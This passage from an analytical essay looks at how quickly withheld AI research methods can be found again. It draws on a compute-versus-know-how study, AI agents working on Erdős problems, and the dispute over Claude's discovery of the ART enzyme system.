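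The gap can also be longer than the lag in method, because an open developer may know what to do but be unable to afford it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of money and know-how. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated how much of the variation came from computing power, from progress shared across the field and from lasting differences between developers.

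For the best models, computing power accounted for about 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Lasting differences between developers mattered more among smaller models, where some companies needed up to 61 times more computing power than others to get the same performance. If these estimates are right, a rival that learned every secret of a leading company would still be well behind without a comparable number of chips.

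Mertens and colleagues count anything that makes a company consistently more efficient as its "secret sauce", including better data and the use of another model as a teacher. Some of this is therefore not a secret method. They also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between strong and weak models from the same developers, so outsiders can't infer from one impressive model that its maker has a method others lack. They calculated computing power from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out the extra computing that a reasoning model uses to answer, so their results are a poor guide to the value of a secret like o1's.

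### Whether AI researchers raise the hazard

AI systems can now do some research, so withheld discoveries in any field could be found again sooner. This depends on whether a model can reach results that nobody has shown it. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems in a 2025 competition held after its training, so it had not just memorised the answers. But the people who set those problems knew that a good student could solve each one, and there is no such assurance that a withheld discovery is within a model's reach.

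Unsolved problems are a harder test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that every month AI agents are solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including some that had been open for decades. That is too many to dismiss, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim and some answers may have come from overlooked old papers that the model had read. Anthropic adds that most discoveries made with AI have been in areas where people can check results fairly quickly.

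How long a withheld method stays secret depends partly on how quickly ideas can be tested, because AI makes ideas easy to produce but not always easy to test. Suppose ten laboratories each test ten ideas a year, and each idea has a one in a thousand chance of being the withheld method. On average, it takes ten years for one of them to find it. If AI agents let every laboratory test two hundred ideas a year, the average wait falls to six months. But if each test needs a training run costing millions of dollars, the laboratories can't afford two hundred, and the wait may hardly change.

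The calculation also assumes that the extra ideas differ from one another. In the tests on software flaws, different models often succeeded and failed on the same targets. If laboratories everywhere use similar models to choose their experiments, many may find the same method within weeks. A method that the models overlook could take longer to find again than before, because fewer people would be trying approaches the models don't suggest.

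### The enzyme system that two groups found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that some 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeating DNA sequences beside one of these genes and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART and does not yet know what it does.

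A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their findings but had told Claude their key results while using it regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

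If Anthropic is right, this is an independent rediscovery of an unpublished result, made largely by an AI system. The lag depends on which part of the result we count. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre's group found the enzymes in 2022 and the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that earlier research had identified the enzyme and that Anthropic claims credit for the repeating pattern beside it. The fairest estimate of the lag for that pattern is therefore somewhat over a year.

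The 21 hours cover only the search itself, after somebody had decided to run it. Even so, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the same analysis, and anyone with a capable model and a public database could attempt a similar one. Mestre says his group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data Claude later found. Once such data are public, a biologist who waits four years to publish now takes a greater risk.

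If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude did not rediscover anything, and his group's results leaked through the software the group used to write them up. NDTV says there is no established evidence for this. The overlap alone does not show a leak, since two searches of the same data can easily find the same pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that other people were looking for similar systems.

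Anthropic's instructions to the agents would help settle how much the agents found for themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes a request for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, but the Irish Times says that Anthropic's scientists did not describe the precise prompts. A request to look for repeats beside the enzyme would have revealed most of the answer. A better test would be to give the same instructions and database to models from companies that never received Mestre's drafts. If several of them picked out ART, his conversations with Claude would not be needed to explain how the agents found it.

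OpenAI faced a similar complaint when its researchers claimed to have solved a famous mathematical problem, because a leading mathematician had been using the company's AI to work on the same problem. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish rediscovery from copying as long as scientists share unpublished work with the same systems that companies use to make discoveries. Mestre has said he will switch to other companies' models, but he would then have to trust those companies.

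### Methods that may be harder to find again

A method is probably easy to find again if it is short to describe and a program can check whether it worked. DeepSeek's recipe meets both conditions. Methods that need a large experiment should take longer to find again, as the failure of DeepSeek's first small models suggests. But a small mathematical model later succeeded, which shows that a method can stop needing a large experiment when a better starting point becomes available.

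Know-how made up of many small choices may also stay secret, because there is no single idea for a rival to discover. Buck and Anders say that outsiders know very little about how leading companies carry out "character training", which shapes how a model behaves towards its users. Even developers who publish their models' weights usually keep their mixture of training data secret. But a rival doesn't need the same mixture if a different one works as well, and secrecy about a method is not evidence that others lack it.

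Companies may find it easier to hide methods inside products that do a whole task, such as writing a research report. Buck and Anders think users of such products learn less about the underlying model, so a launch would give rivals fewer hints than o1's did.

Failed experiments are perhaps the least likely results to get out, because no product reveals them. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that training agents on longer tasks would not by itself bring enormous gains. DeepSeek published its failures with step-by-step rewards and search. Other laboratories could have discovered the same problems on their own, but the publication spared each of them some of the expense of repeating the experiments.
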